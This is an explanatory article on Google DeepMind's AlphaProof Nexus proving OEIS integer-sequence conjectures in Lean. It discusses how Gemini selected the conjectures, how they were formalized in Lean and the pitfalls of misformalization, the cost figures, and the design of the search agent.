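# AlphaProof Nexus and the 44 OEIS conjectures it proved in Lean

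## The encyclopedia, the proof assistant and the result

The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) is a free public database of hundreds of thousands of number sequences, including the primes and the Fibonacci numbers. Besides proved facts about these sequences, it contains many conjectures, which are statements that someone believes but nobody has proved. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that its system AlphaProof Nexus had attempted 492 of these open conjectures and proved 44, about one in eleven. The system combines a large language model with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

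Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) announced the result in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, a preprint dated 21 May. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 8 October 2026. On the same day, the Science Media Center Germany, a service for journalists, released comments from three mathematicians in *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026). Johannes Schmitt, of ETH Zurich, considered the work an interesting data point for May 2026 but clearly less significant than the proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic published later in the year. He praised the team for releasing proofs both in Lean and in ordinary mathematical prose, but pointed out that AlphaProof Nexus is not public. Outsiders can therefore recheck the proofs but cannot rerun the search that found them.

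Newer systems have since settled far more famous problems, but the OEIS result is still worth studying because it covers hundreds of small questions of a similar type, with a record of which ones were proved. Understanding that record requires knowing what an OEIS conjecture is and what it means for a computer to check a proof of one.

### What an OEIS entry contains

Neil Sloane began collecting integer sequences as a graduate student in 1964 and put the collection online in the 1990s. Every sequence has a permanent label, its A-number. Each entry gives the sequence's first terms, a name that is usually also the definition, and an offset, which is the index of the first term. It also has comments, formulas, worked examples, short programs that compute the terms, and links to related sequences. Contributors sign and date much of this material.

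OEIS entries have a simple raw format. In *Number of nonempty subsets of {1..n} whose elements have an odd average*, for instance, each line begins with a two-character tag: %S for the terms, %N for the name, %F for a formula, %e for an example, and %o for a program. The formula, which a contributor signed in September 2022, gives the sequence as the difference of two other sequences. The example lists all 13 subsets for n = 6.

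One of the two sequences in that difference is the OEIS's A051293, which counts the nonempty subsets of {1, ..., n} whose average is a whole number. It also supplied one of the 44 proved conjectures. For n = 3 the set {1, 2, 3} has seven nonempty subsets, and five of them qualify:

- {1}, with average 1
- {2}, with average 2
- {3}, with average 3
- {1, 3}, with average 2
- {1, 2, 3}, with average 2

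The other two, {1, 2} and {2, 3}, have averages 1.5 and 2.5, so the third term is 5. The sequence begins 1, 2, 5, 8, 15, and the entry lists terms into the billions.

### How a conjecture gets there

Anyone with an account can propose a comment on an OEIS entry. Volunteer editors review it before it appears, and may ask the contributor to reword it or test it against more terms. They do not ask for a proof if the contributor labels the statement as a conjecture, and nobody is then responsible for proving or disproving it.

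A contributor to A051293 did this in 2002. The comment begins with the claim that the nth term, a(n), grows like 2ⁿ⁺¹/n. That much is easy to believe. The average of a subset with k elements is an integer exactly when k divides the sum of the elements, which ought to happen about one time in k. Most subsets of {1, ..., n} have roughly n/2 elements, so about 2/n of all 2ⁿ subsets should qualify. The contributor then went further and conjectured a series of corrections:

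a(n) ≈ (2ⁿ⁺¹/n) · (1 + 1/n + 3/n² + 13/n³ + 75/n⁴ + 541/n⁵)

with an error inside the bracket that shrinks faster than 1/n⁵. The coefficients 1, 1, 3, 13, 75, 541 are themselves the start of an OEIS sequence, A000670, which counts the ways to rank labelled objects when ties are allowed. (Two objects give three rankings: either one first, or a tie.) Why rankings with ties should have anything to do with integer averages is not obvious from the definition.

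The listed terms seem to support the conjecture strongly, though. For example, the thirtieth term is 74,251,094, which is 3.728% more than 2³¹/30. The first correction, 1/30, gives an excess of 3.333%, the first two give 3.667%, and all five give 3.726%.

Many OEIS conjectures begin when a contributor writes a program, prints several dozen terms, and notices a pattern. Every term might be divisible by 3, or two sequences with unrelated definitions might agree in every computed term. The contributor then adds the pattern to the entry, labeled "conjecture". Such evidence can mislead. If n points on a circle are joined by straight lines, the greatest possible number of regions inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for the first five values of n, which suggests doubling, but the next term is 31. For most patterns that hold for fifty terms, though, the only problem is that the contributor had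 no proof.

Given this history, an "open" OEIS conjecture is not necessarily hard, unlike a famous open problem that people have tried hard to solve without success. It may have stood for twenty years only because the few people who read the comment never worked on it, and the entry seldom shows whether that is the case.

Editorial review does not catch every error. OEIS entry A082550 counts the sets of distinct positive integers that have an integer average and largest element n. A signed formula from 2006 gives its nth term as A051293(n+1) − A051293(n). Under the entries' current indexing, this is off by one. For n = 2 the formula gives 5 − 2 = 3, but the listed term is 1, since {2} is the only such set. The correct difference is A051293(n) − A051293(n−1). A human reader can correct the index almost without noticing, but a computer that takes the formula literally ends up with a false statement.

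### What Lean checks

Lean is a proof assistant, a language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. For example, here is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even, with its proof, in Lean.

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨x, hx⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨y, hy⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨x + y, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. It introduces two natural numbers a and b, assumes that each is even, and asserts that a + b is even. The rest is the proof. Each line is a tactic, an instruction that carries out one step of reasoning. The first tactic uses the fact that a is even to obtain a number x with a = x + x. The second likewise obtains y with b = y + y. The third gives x + y as half of a + b and checks the remaining arithmetic with `omega`, a tactic that settles simple equations and inequalities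 between whole numbers.

Lean's compiler runs the proof one tactic at a time and keeps track of the goals, the statements that still need proof. If a tactic does not apply, the compiler stops with an error message that shows where and why. If no goals remain at the end, the proof is complete. Tsoukalas and colleagues explain that AlphaProof Nexus feeds the error messages back to the language model, which then edits the file and tries again.

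Some tactics are long, intricate programs, and such programs have bugs. But every tactic must produce an explicit proof in Lean's basic logical language, which a much smaller program, the kernel, checks step by step. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot get a wrong one accepted unless the kernel is also faulty. Readers therefore mainly need to trust the kernel and a short list of standard axioms, and hardly need to trust the person or model that wrote the proof.

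The word `Even` in the example comes from Mathlib, a library of definitions and proved theorems that volunteers have built up over years. It covers much of undergraduate mathematics and a good deal beyond it. Someone writing a proof about prime numbers can use Mathlib's definition of a prime instead of writing their own, and can cite thousands of standard results by name.

Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it. If the example had ended in `sorry` after the second tactic, the file would still have compiled, with a warning. An author can therefore lay out a long argument, check that the pieces fit together, and fill the gaps later. Tsoukalas and colleagues call such a file a proof sketch. AlphaProof Nexus starts from a sketch with `sorry` in place of the conjecture's proof, and it succeeds when it returns the same conjecture with no `sorry` left anywhere.

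### What a checked proof guarantees

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement is guaranteed to follow from Lean's axioms. For practical purposes, this removes the usual worry that a plausible proof written by a language model contains a wrong step, so no referee needs to check the steps.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement, however, and Lean cannot check whether that statement matches the conjecture as it was originally meant. If the translation into Lean is wrong (a misformalization), Lean will certify a correct proof of a different claim. Tsoukalas and colleagues met this problem with question 57 on a list of open problems by the mathematician Ben Green, which asks whether two families of functions coincide. The agent settled a version for real-valued functions, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. The first proof was still valid,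 but it left his question open. The team then used numerical experiments to find a candidate counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it is a counterexample.

The 2002 comment on A051293 contains a similar trap. Besides the version with five corrections, the contributor gave a general formula for any number of corrections, but put the error term outside the product with 2ⁿ⁺¹/n. Read literally, the formula means that the gap between a(n) and the approximation shrinks to zero as n grows. The gap actually grows without limit, because the first omitted correction is also multiplied by 2ⁿ⁺¹/n. A literal translation into Lean would therefore be false, and a proof of its negation would pass every check but establish nothing useful about integer averages. Tsoukalas and colleagues present the version with five corrections as their theorem, with the error term inside the bracket,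 where the contributor surely meant it to be.

The figure of 44 therefore depends on human judgment as well as on Lean's kernel. It includes only conjectures for which a manual review found that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture and that no earlier proof existed.

### The other results and the price

The same system also resolved 9 of 353 open problems from the catalogue of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. Tsoukalas and colleagues also report that it answered a fifteen-year-old question in algebraic geometry, improved a convergence bound in convex optimization, proved a graph theory conjecture that a computer program had generated in 1996, and settled several conjectures in quantum optics.

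The preprint gives a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem for the Erdős problems alone, but press coverage has often applied it to the OEIS proofs as well. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* lists the Erdős problems, the OEIS conjectures and the results in geometry and optimization, and then gives the cost as a few hundred dollars per problem. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* applies the figure to both the Erdős problems and the OEIS conjectures, although one of the preprint's authors works there. The preprint's abstract gives the cost and the OEIS count in the same sentence, which may explain the error.

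The preprint gives no cost for the OEIS conjectures, and estimating it from the Erdős figure would be risky because costs varied widely even among the nine solved Erdős problems. One cost less than about 25 dollars on average, while others cost several hundred. Tsoukalas and colleagues also caution that these costs exclude what the team spent on the 344 Erdős problems that the agent failed to solve.

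## Choosing 492 conjectures

Gemini, Google's language model, chose the OEIS conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus attempted, so they are not a random sample. Tsoukalas and colleagues began with a corpus of 2,649 open conjectures and prompted Gemini to pick 500 that were mathematically interesting, promising for automated proof, and neither trivial nor famous. A Gemini-based agent then translated the 500 into Lean. Eight translations became unusable when the team moved to a newer version of Lean, which left 492.

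Losing those eight conjectures hardly affects the success rate, which would have been 10.4% (52 out of 500) if the agent had proved all of them and 8.8% if it had proved none. Gemini's selection matters much more, because the model discarded about four in five conjectures, partly by judging which ones a machine could prove.

### What passed the four criteria

Tsoukalas and colleagues do not explain how Gemini applied the criteria, but some of the conjectures it chose are easy to inspect. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, ran other language models on the same 492 conjectures and published short descriptions of 100 that the models settled (*OEIS Open*, 2026).

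The ban on trivial conjectures did not exclude statements that a finite computation can decide. For OEIS entry A340592, one writes the prime factors of n side by side and takes the remainder when the resulting number is divided by n. A 2021 conjecture states that 28,749 is the smallest composite number with remainder zero. The prime factors of 28,749 are 3, 7, 37 and 37, and 373,737 is 13 × 28,749. A short program can test every smaller number, so the only real difficulty is getting Lean's kernel to check the computation.

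Gemini's standard for an interesting conjecture is less clear. One conjecture it picked is that no remainder occurs more often than 8 when the digit sum of n is divided by the digit sum of n + 1. Many number theorists would call this recreational because it depends on writing numbers in base ten.

The selection excludes famous problems but includes some statements related to them. In 2014 the number theorist Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured that every odd number above 61 equals 2p + q for primes p and q, with a further condition on p. He added that this would imply the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The 492 conjectures include this implication, which an agent can prove without settling either conjecture. An obscure conjecture that implies a famous one may also be in the set, and it would be at least as hard to prove. Adamczewski notes that mathematicians would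 often accept a proof of such a link as a final answer to the obscure conjecture, but his test counts only a proof or disproof of the obscure conjecture itself.

The request for good candidates for automated proof affects the success rate most directly. AlphaProof Nexus runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so models from the same family picked the conjectures and wrote the proofs. The success rate therefore depends on both the selection of conjectures and the system's ability to prove them. Selecting conjectures this way isn't improper, since mathematicians also choose problems they think they can solve.

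Gemini did not always choose well. It accepted a 2016 conjecture by Neil Sloane that a sequence matches, up to a shift, another sequence shown in Figure 8 of a paper. Nobody can state this conjecture in Lean without the numbers from the figure, and the Lean version was empty.

### What the team did not disclose

Tsoukalas and colleagues do not describe how they extracted 2,649 open conjectures from the more than 385,000 entries in the OEIS. They do not say how they established that each conjecture was open, which version of Gemini made the selection, or whether anyone checked its choices. The manual review they report concerns the conjectures their agent proved.

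The label "open" is unreliable even in a more closely supervised collection. Formal Conjectures is Google DeepMind's public repository of research problems stated in Lean, and human reviewers check every contribution. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Conjectures* on a fixed set of 100 supposedly open statements from the repository. Volunteers later reclassified 17 as solved, and the contributors had not known that three of those were already settled in the literature.

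The 492 are Lean statements produced by a model, and some do not match their conjectures. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, sent in August 2026 to SeqFan, a mailing list for OEIS enthusiasts, Adamczewski (2026) wrote that he had used the statements without checking them further. Antti Karttunen replied that the statement for A379240, his own conjecture, had confused one sequence with another. An unknown number of the 492 are not open conjectures from the OEIS.

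### Who proposed the conjectures, and when

Adamczewski also investigated where the 492 conjectures came from. They concern 444 sequences, since some entries supplied more than one. He downloaded each sequence's OEIS record and full revision history and gave them to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. The model matched each Lean statement to a passage in the entry and identified who had proposed the conjecture and when, distinguishing proposers from people who had only edited or checked the entry. It found a proposer for 488 conjectures and a date for 489, and it rated 443 of its answers as high-confidence.

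The dates usually show when the text first entered the database, and they can be slightly off. Adamczewski's table gives 2003 for the conjecture about subsets with integer averages, which Benoit Cloitre made in 2002.

The 492 conjectures came from 127 proposers. Sun, of Nanjing University, proposed about 180 of them, or 37%, while the others averaged fewer than three each. He often defines a sequence as the number of ways to write n in some form and conjectures that the number is never zero. In 2018, for example, he conjectured that every whole number above 1 is the sum of two squares and two numbers from the list 1, 3, 10, 35, ..., the binomial coefficients "2k + 1 choose k". Thus 2 = 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 and 3 = 0 + 1 + 1 + 1.

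Another prolific proposer is Peter Bala, a longtime OEIS contributor. Adamczewski does not state how many of the 492 conjectures are Bala's, but Bala proposed 17 of the 100 in the table, 11 of them in 2022 or 2023. In many of his conjectures, certain terms of a sequence differ by a multiple of a high power of a prime. One of them is about the number of words on a three-letter alphabet that consist of three blocks of length n, each a rearrangement of the others. There are 3 such words for n = 1 and 111,753 for n = 5, a difference of 111,750, or 894 × 5³. Bala's conjecture implies that for every prime p from 5 upward, the count for n = p exceeds the count for n = 1 by a multiple of p³.

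More than a third of the success rate depends on how well the agent handles one proposer's conjectures. Conjectures by the same person also tend to resemble one another, so a method that proves one may prove several. The success rate is therefore weaker evidence about OEIS conjectures in general than it would be if the 492 conjectures were unrelated.

The conjectures also vary widely in age, with those in Adamczewski's table dating from 2003 to 2025. Ten are from 2025, so they were less than 17 months old when DeepMind's preprint appeared. The table covers only conjectures that a model settled, so the full set may have a different mix of ages.

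### How much attention they had received

Adamczewski measured attention to each sequence by counting the links and references on its OEIS entry, leaving out material internal to the OEIS. He also searched the full text of works in OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly literature, for the sequence's A-number or web address. Because other disciplines use similar codes with different meanings, he counted an A-number alone only in works from four mathematical subfields. Works in other fields had to contain the web address, or both the A-number and a mention of the OEIS. He excluded references to DeepMind's own results, which had already begun to appear on OEIS entries.

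The entries for 47% of the conjectures, or about 230, list no links or references. Adamczewski concludes that most of the 492 have probably received little attention, though he cautions that the data cannot establish this reliably.

Both measures concern sequences, but the question is about conjectures. Entry A001359, for instance, lists the smaller prime of each twin pair, and mathematicians have written about twin primes for more than a century. The conjecture Gemini took from this entry dates from 2016 and concerns the primes p for which p! (the product 1 × 2 × ... × p) leaves remainder 1 when divided by the next prime. A paper about twin primes may cite the entry without mentioning the conjecture.

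The measures can also understate how much attention a conjecture has received. A mathematician may study it without citing the OEIS, or may spend a month on it, fail, and publish nothing. A lack of references therefore suggests, but does not show, that nobody has tried to resolve the conjecture.

### What selection does to the success rate

The agent proved 44 of the 492 conjectures, or 8.9%. That rate can't be assumed to hold for the other 2,157 in the corpus, because Gemini was instructed to take provability into account when choosing the 492.

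If the agent could prove none of the other 2,157 conjectures, its success rate for the whole corpus would be 44 out of 2,649, or 1.7%. If those 2,157 were as provable as the chosen ones, it would prove about 237 in total, or 8.9%. The true rate could be even higher, because Gemini also had to leave out trivial conjectures, which are the easiest to prove.

A random sample would have avoided the problem. Adamczewski, for example, ran a more expensive test on a random 100 of the 492, and the best model settled 44. He could reasonably estimate from this that the best models would settle about 216 of the 492 on the same budget. Tsoukalas and colleagues report no comparable test on the conjectures that Gemini rejected.

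### Why the Erdős rate is lower

On the Erdős problems, the same agent succeeded with 9 of 353 statements (2.5%). The OEIS rate is three and a half times as high, a gap that luck alone would rarely produce with samples of this size. But the two sets differ in ways besides difficulty, so the gap doesn't establish that OEIS conjectures are that much easier.

The most obvious difference is how the problems were selected. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the agent on every Erdős statement in Formal Conjectures as of early February 2026, without picking the tractable ones. They acknowledge a milder bias, since volunteers had formalized only part of a catalogue of more than 1,200 problems and presumably favored those that are easy to state in Lean.

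Selection could conceivably explain the whole gap. If the agent's true rate on the 2,649 OEIS conjectures were also 2.5%, it could prove about 68 of them, and Gemini's 492 picks would have had to include 44 of those. Gemini would then have found about two thirds of the provable conjectures while choosing less than a fifth of the corpus, which would be impressive but not absurd for a model told to look for them.

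Problems can also be selected for difficulty. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose 68 of its 652 open problems for their interest and apparent difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI models on them, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than the one behind AlphaProof Nexus, solved 3%, and the others solved none. Epoch AI's web page for the test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), nevertheless lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

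Bloom had earlier criticized using his whole catalogue to measure AI progress, because its problems vary enormously in difficulty and in how much people have worked on them. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. That description would also fit many OEIS conjectures.

The Erdős figure also counts statements, and one problem can include several. Adamczewski and Bloom trace the nine successes to seven problems, of which they consider four unambiguously resolved. For example, the two questions that had been open for 56 years are both parts of problem 12, whose third part remains open. Tsoukalas and colleagues do not say how many distinct problems the 353 statements represent, so their figures do not give a success rate per problem.

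Other AI systems had also tried the Erdős problems first. Firsching and colleagues mention that the mathematician Boris Alexeev had already proved problem 124 with Aristotle, another AI prover, from a statement in the same repository. Each such proof removes a relatively easy problem from the open list, which lowers the next system's success rate. AI systems had probably tried the OEIS conjectures less.

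The costs are some evidence that the OEIS conjectures were easier than the Erdős problems. In correspondence with Adamczewski, the AlphaProof Nexus team estimated that the OEIS conjectures it settled cost about $10 each on average, and up to about $50 for the hardest few, compared with a few hundred dollars for a typical solved Erdős problem. However, this comparison covers only solved problems, and Gemini had chosen the OEIS conjectures partly because they looked provable.

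## Stating a sequence conjecture in Lean

A conjecture on the OEIS is usually a sentence or two of English and formulas, which DeepMind's Gemini-based agent had to translate into Lean. Researchers call such translation by an AI model autoformalization.

Open conjectures are riskier to translate into Lean than theorems. Someone who formalizes a known theorem along with its proof soon notices a wrong statement, because the proof fails. An open conjecture has no proof to provide this check, so its formal statement can contain subtle inaccuracies, according to the documentation of the *Formal Conjectures* repository.

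### A Lean file for A051293

The Lean file for an OEIS conjecture defines the sequence, gives a few test lemmas about its first terms, and ends with the conjecture as the target theorem. The code below is an illustration based on the OEIS entry for A051293, not DeepMind's own file. It omits the opening lines, which load Mathlib and the `answer` notation.

```lean
def a (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.Icc 1 n).powerset.filter
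    fun s => s.Nonempty ∧ s.card ∣ ∑ x ∈ s, x).card

theorem test_3 : a 3 = 5 := by decide +kernel
theorem test_4 : a 4 = 8 := by decide +kernel

theorem target :
    answer(default) ↔
      Tendsto (fun n : ℕ =>
        let x : ℝ := n
        x ^ 5 * (a n * x / 2 ^ (n + 1) -
          (1 + 1 / x + 3 / x ^ 2 + 13 / x ^ 3
            + 75 / x ^ 4 + 541 / x ^ 5)))
        atTop (𝓝 0) := by
  sorry
```

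The definition counts the nonempty subsets of {1, ..., n} whose size divides the sum of their elements. It tests divisibility instead of computing the average, which avoids fractions.

The test lemmas state that a(3) = 5 and a(4) = 8, the third and fourth terms in the OEIS. The tactic `decide +kernel` proves them by having Lean's kernel do the count. Tsoukalas and colleagues required their agent to prove test lemmas for each sequence before it attempted the conjecture.

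It would be easy to make a mistake in this definition. Without the condition `s.Nonempty`, a(3) would be 6, because the empty set has size 0 and sum 0, and 0 divides 0 in Lean. If the definition used {0, ..., n} instead of {1, ..., n}, a(3) would be 8. Either mistake would make the first test lemma false, so the agent could not prove it.

In the target theorem, x is n treated as a real number, and `a n * x / 2 ^ (n + 1)` is the ratio of a(n) to 2ⁿ⁺¹/n. The error is this ratio minus Cloitre's approximation, which includes five corrections. Cloitre conjectured that the error shrinks faster than 1/n⁵, meaning that n⁵ times the error tends to 0 as n grows. `Tendsto`, `atTop` and `𝓝 0` express this limit in Mathlib.

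Cloitre's more general version, which allows any number of corrections, would need a second definition for A000670, the sequence that supplies the coefficients. That definition could also contain errors, so it would need its own test lemmas.

### Leaving the answer open

The target theorem states that `answer(default)` is true if and only if the conjecture is true. The agent may replace `default` with `True`, which makes the theorem equivalent to the conjecture, or with `False`, which makes it equivalent to the conjecture's negation. It must then prove the resulting theorem. Comments in DeepMind's input files mark what the agent may edit: the answer, the proof, and a space for extra definitions and lemmas.

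Allowing disproofs matters because some patterns in computed terms eventually fail. In 2013, for example, Sun conjectured an upper bound on every term of A232616. In a test by Adamczewski, a language model showed that the bound fails for n = 550,172. An agent that could only attempt proofs would have used its whole budget trying to prove this false conjecture.

With the `answer` form, an agent could in principle put the conjecture itself in the slot. The theorem would then be trivial, since every statement is equivalent to itself. Firsching and colleagues explain in *Formal Conjectures* that Lean can check that an answer leads to a valid proof but not that the answer is meaningful. For yes-or-no questions, a reader only has to check that the slot contains `True` or `False`.

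A subtler error is to put the quantifier over n in the wrong place. Many of Sun's conjectures state that a(n) > 0 for every n. A careless translation might introduce n at the start of the theorem and then assert `answer(default) ↔ 0 < a n`, so that the same answer would have to be right for every n. With `True`, the theorem would mean that all terms are positive, and with `False`, that none are. If a single term were zero and the rest positive, the original conjecture would be false, but the agent could prove neither version.

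The Formal Conjectures repository has since dropped this form, partly because of such scope problems and partly to make external proof checking easier. It now states each yes-or-no question directly as a conjecture, and a solver can prove either the conjecture or its negation.

### Why sequences are easier to translate

Adamczewski argues that sequence conjectures are relatively unlikely to be misformalized because they generally involve only integers and elementary operations. The definition of A051293, for instance, uses finite sets, sums, divisibility and counting, so a reader who knows a little Lean can check it in a few minutes.

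By contrast, the Formal Conjectures repository includes an open 1974 conjecture by Robin Hartshorne about vector bundles on projective space. Its Lean statement is only a few lines long, but terms such as "vector bundle" depend on long chains of other definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change the conjecture.

A Mathlib definition can also be correct but wrong for the purpose. Erdős problem 274 asks whether a group can be divided into cosets (shifted copies of subgroups) of different sizes, so that every element belongs to exactly one. According to Firsching and colleagues, an early Lean version used Mathlib's `Partition`. When the parts are subgroups, `Partition` requires only that they generate the whole group, not that every element belongs to one of them, so the contributors had to write a new definition.

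OEIS sequences also come with published terms, which formalizers use heavily as tests. The Formal Conjectures repository contains 1,800 Lean statements from the OEIS, of which 1,455 (81%) are supporting statements, such as tests and basic facts about definitions. The share for the Erdős problems is 19%.

Not every OEIS conjecture is elementary, though, because an integer sequence can be defined using advanced mathematics. One of the 492 is about finite groups with a given number of automorphisms, which are the symmetries of a group's structure.

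### Checking definitions in bulk

*Sequencelib* (Moreira and Stubbs, 2026) describes a much larger effort to formalize OEIS sequences. The library, developed at the University of Texas at Austin, has Lean definitions for more than 25,000 sequences and more than 1.6 million theorems about individual terms, or about 64 per sequence. An automated pipeline produced them, partly by translating existing Standard ML programs into Lean.

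Each definition in Sequencelib can carry a tag with the sequence's A-number, its offset, and the last index to check. The paper's example is the powers of two, with offset 0 and last index 10. Sequencelib computes the eleven terms from 2⁰ = 1 to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 and generates a theorem for each. Lean accepts the tag only if the kernel accepts all eleven proofs.

These theorems do not show that the definition matches the OEIS, because Sequencelib computes the terms from the definition itself. If someone defined the powers of two as 3ⁿ by mistake, Sequencelib would generate a correct proof that the term with index 2 is 9. To catch that error, a user has to supply the published terms. Sequencelib's server can then compare them with the definition's values, or try to prove that the definition gives them. DeepMind's test lemmas essentially do the second.

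Both options are easiest when Lean can run the definition as a program, but some definitions describe a number without giving a way to compute it. Moreira and Stubbs cite a definition of the prime powers that uses Mathlib's general function for "the nth number with this property". Sequencelib generates its theorems automatically only for definitions that Lean can run. DeepMind's agent was less restricted because it could search for a proof of a test lemma as it would for any other theorem.

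Agreement on the first few terms doesn't guarantee that a definition is right. For example, if a sequence counts the most regions that chords between n points can divide a circle into, the formula 2ⁿ⁻¹ would pass the first five test lemmas and fail the sixth. A proof that two independent definitions agree for every n is much stronger evidence. Sequencelib has such a proof for A000001, which counts the essentially different groups with n elements. One definition counts these groups directly, and the other counts them as subgroups of a group of permutations.

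### What test lemmas miss

Even when the sequence is defined correctly, the Lean statement of the conjecture can be wrong. It may cover the wrong values of n, use "for all" in place of "for some" or vice versa, or lack a necessary hypothesis. Test lemmas cannot detect these errors because they only concern the terms of the sequence.

Lean's natural numbers include zero, but many OEIS sequences start at index 1, and this mismatch is a common source of errors. In the file above, a(0) is 0, although the OEIS lists no such term. This does not affect the target theorem, because a limit does not depend on any single value of n. But if the conjecture were that every term is positive, a translation that began "for all natural numbers n" would be false, and both test lemmas would still pass.

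Shifted indices cause similar problems. If the Lean definition numbered the terms from 0, a(3) would be 8, and the first test lemma would fail. But if the same model wrote the definition and the tests, it could make the same mistake in both. The tests would then pass, and the Lean version of Cloitre's conjecture would be false, because each term is roughly twice the one before.

Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Bala's sequence A357569, for example, is given by binomial(3n, n)² − 27·binomial(2n, n). For n = 1 this is 9 − 54 = −45, but Lean would return 0 if the definition used natural numbers. Test lemmas can reveal this kind of error.

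The same rule can go unnoticed in the conjecture itself. Bala's conjecture about three-block words implies that the counts 111,753 and 3 differ by a multiple of 5³. The order of subtraction doesn't matter for this in ordinary arithmetic, but with Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 111,753 is 0, which is a multiple of every number. A translator who wrote the subtraction in that order would make a hard conjecture trivial, and tests of the sequence's terms would not detect the mistake.

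In Lean, dividing natural numbers rounds down. Firsching and colleagues give the example of 1 / 2 * 2, which is 0 for natural numbers but 1 for fractions. If the target theorem for A051293 used natural numbers inside Cloitre's approximation, all five corrections would be 0 from n = 4 onward and the conjecture would be false, so the illustration converts n to a real number first.

Lean also defines division by zero as zero, so that every division has a value. If a definition of A051293 divided each subset's sum by its size, the empty set would have an average of 0. Since 0 is a whole number, the definition would count the empty set unless it excluded it.

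Firsching and colleagues classified 291 misformalizations that contributors had fixed in the Formal Conjectures repository. They attributed 35% to subtleties of Lean's types and operations, including the treatment of zero and subtraction. Another 48% misrepresented the source in other ways, such as a wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis, and 8% arose from conventions the source left unstated. For example, Ben Green's problem 58 is implicitly about sufficiently large N, but the Lean version at first covered every N from 1 upward.

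These percentages are for the whole repository, and nobody has measured the error rate for the 492 OEIS conjectures alone. But they suggest that many mistakes are in parts of a statement that test lemmas don't check.

### Two false disproofs

Within six hours of Adamczewski's announcement in August 2026, readers of the SeqFan list had found two misformalized conjectures that models had "disproved". One was Karttunen's conjecture on A379240, whose Lean version contained a mix-up between A376418 and A129251. D. S. McNeil found the other, a conjecture that a certain sequence has a value for every positive n. A model had "disproved" it by taking n = 0.

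No test of the listed terms could have caught McNeil's example, because the error was in the range of n. For A379240, a test lemma should have failed if the confusion was in the definition of the main sequence, unless the right and wrong versions begin with the same terms. If the confusion was in another sequence that the conjecture mentions, tests of the main sequence alone could have passed. Nobody in the discussion said where the confusion was, or whether the definitions had passed their tests.

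One AI model did identify the problem with n = 0. Adamczewski explained that several AI systems had worked on each conjecture. DeepMind's team used one to write the Lean statement. In his own test, a second model had to prove or disprove that statement and was scored only on that. Another model then received the finished proof and the OEIS entry, and wrote an explanation in plain language. For McNeil's example, it wrote that 0 is not positive, so the argument did not disprove the original conjecture. McNeil suggested a separate category for such cases, alongside "proved" and "disproved".

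Another member of the list, M. F. Hasler, asked whether a small slip in a definition could invalidate any machine-checked proof in this way. Hasler noted that even basic terms vary in meaning: the French word for "positive" includes zero, and only some mathematicians require a ring to be commutative. Adamczewski confirmed that the two conjectures were misformalized.

### Distrusting cheap results

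Adamczewski recommended being skeptical of any result that cost a model less than $5, because he expects misformalized conjectures to be easier and take less computation to settle than correctly formalized ones. Karttunen's example cost less than $1 and McNeil's about $1, while a proof of the A051293 conjecture cost $33.

Automated provers regularly attempt the statements in the Formal Conjectures repository, and when people inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find misformalizations.

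There is little evidence for the $5 threshold. Adamczewski said it was only his vague impression that results costing more than a few dollars had a good chance of being about the right statement. The rule also casts doubt on many results that are probably sound. The average cost of each conjecture GPT-5.5 settled was $6, so it probably settled a good number of correctly translated ones for less than $5. With better or cheaper models, more sound results would fall below the threshold.

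The rule also misses errors that do not make a conjecture easier. Firsching and colleagues describe an audit of 100 statements from the Formal Conjectures repository, half of them solved research problems and the rest simpler supporting statements. Despite the repository's human review, 14 did not match their sources. Seven of these were still at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. A low price might have exposed the three weaker ones, and perhaps some of the four unprovable ones if a model could easily disprove them, but probably not the other seven.

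Even when a proof is expensive to find, someone still needs to compare the Lean statement with the original, as DeepMind's reviewers did for the 44 proved conjectures. But a proof of the wrong statement can help to correct it. Erdős problems 125 and 741 both ask about the "density" of a set of whole numbers. The Lean versions initially used natural density, which is the limit of the set's share of the numbers up to N as N grows. This limit does not exist for every set. After AlphaProof Nexus found proofs using that definition, the problems' wording changed to "lower density" in problem 125 and "upper density" in the first part of problem 741, both of which always exist. Tsoukalas and colleagues report that the agent then solved the corrected versions too.

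## How the agent searches for a proof

AlphaProof Nexus begins each search with a Lean file like the one above for A051293. Tsoukalas and colleagues built four versions of the search agent and used the most elaborate, the full-featured agent, for the OEIS conjectures. It is easiest to understand as the simplest version, the basic agent, with parts added.

### The basic agent

The basic agent runs several subagents in parallel, all following the same procedure. Each starts from the same file and gets no information from the others. As soon as one finds a complete proof, the rest stop.

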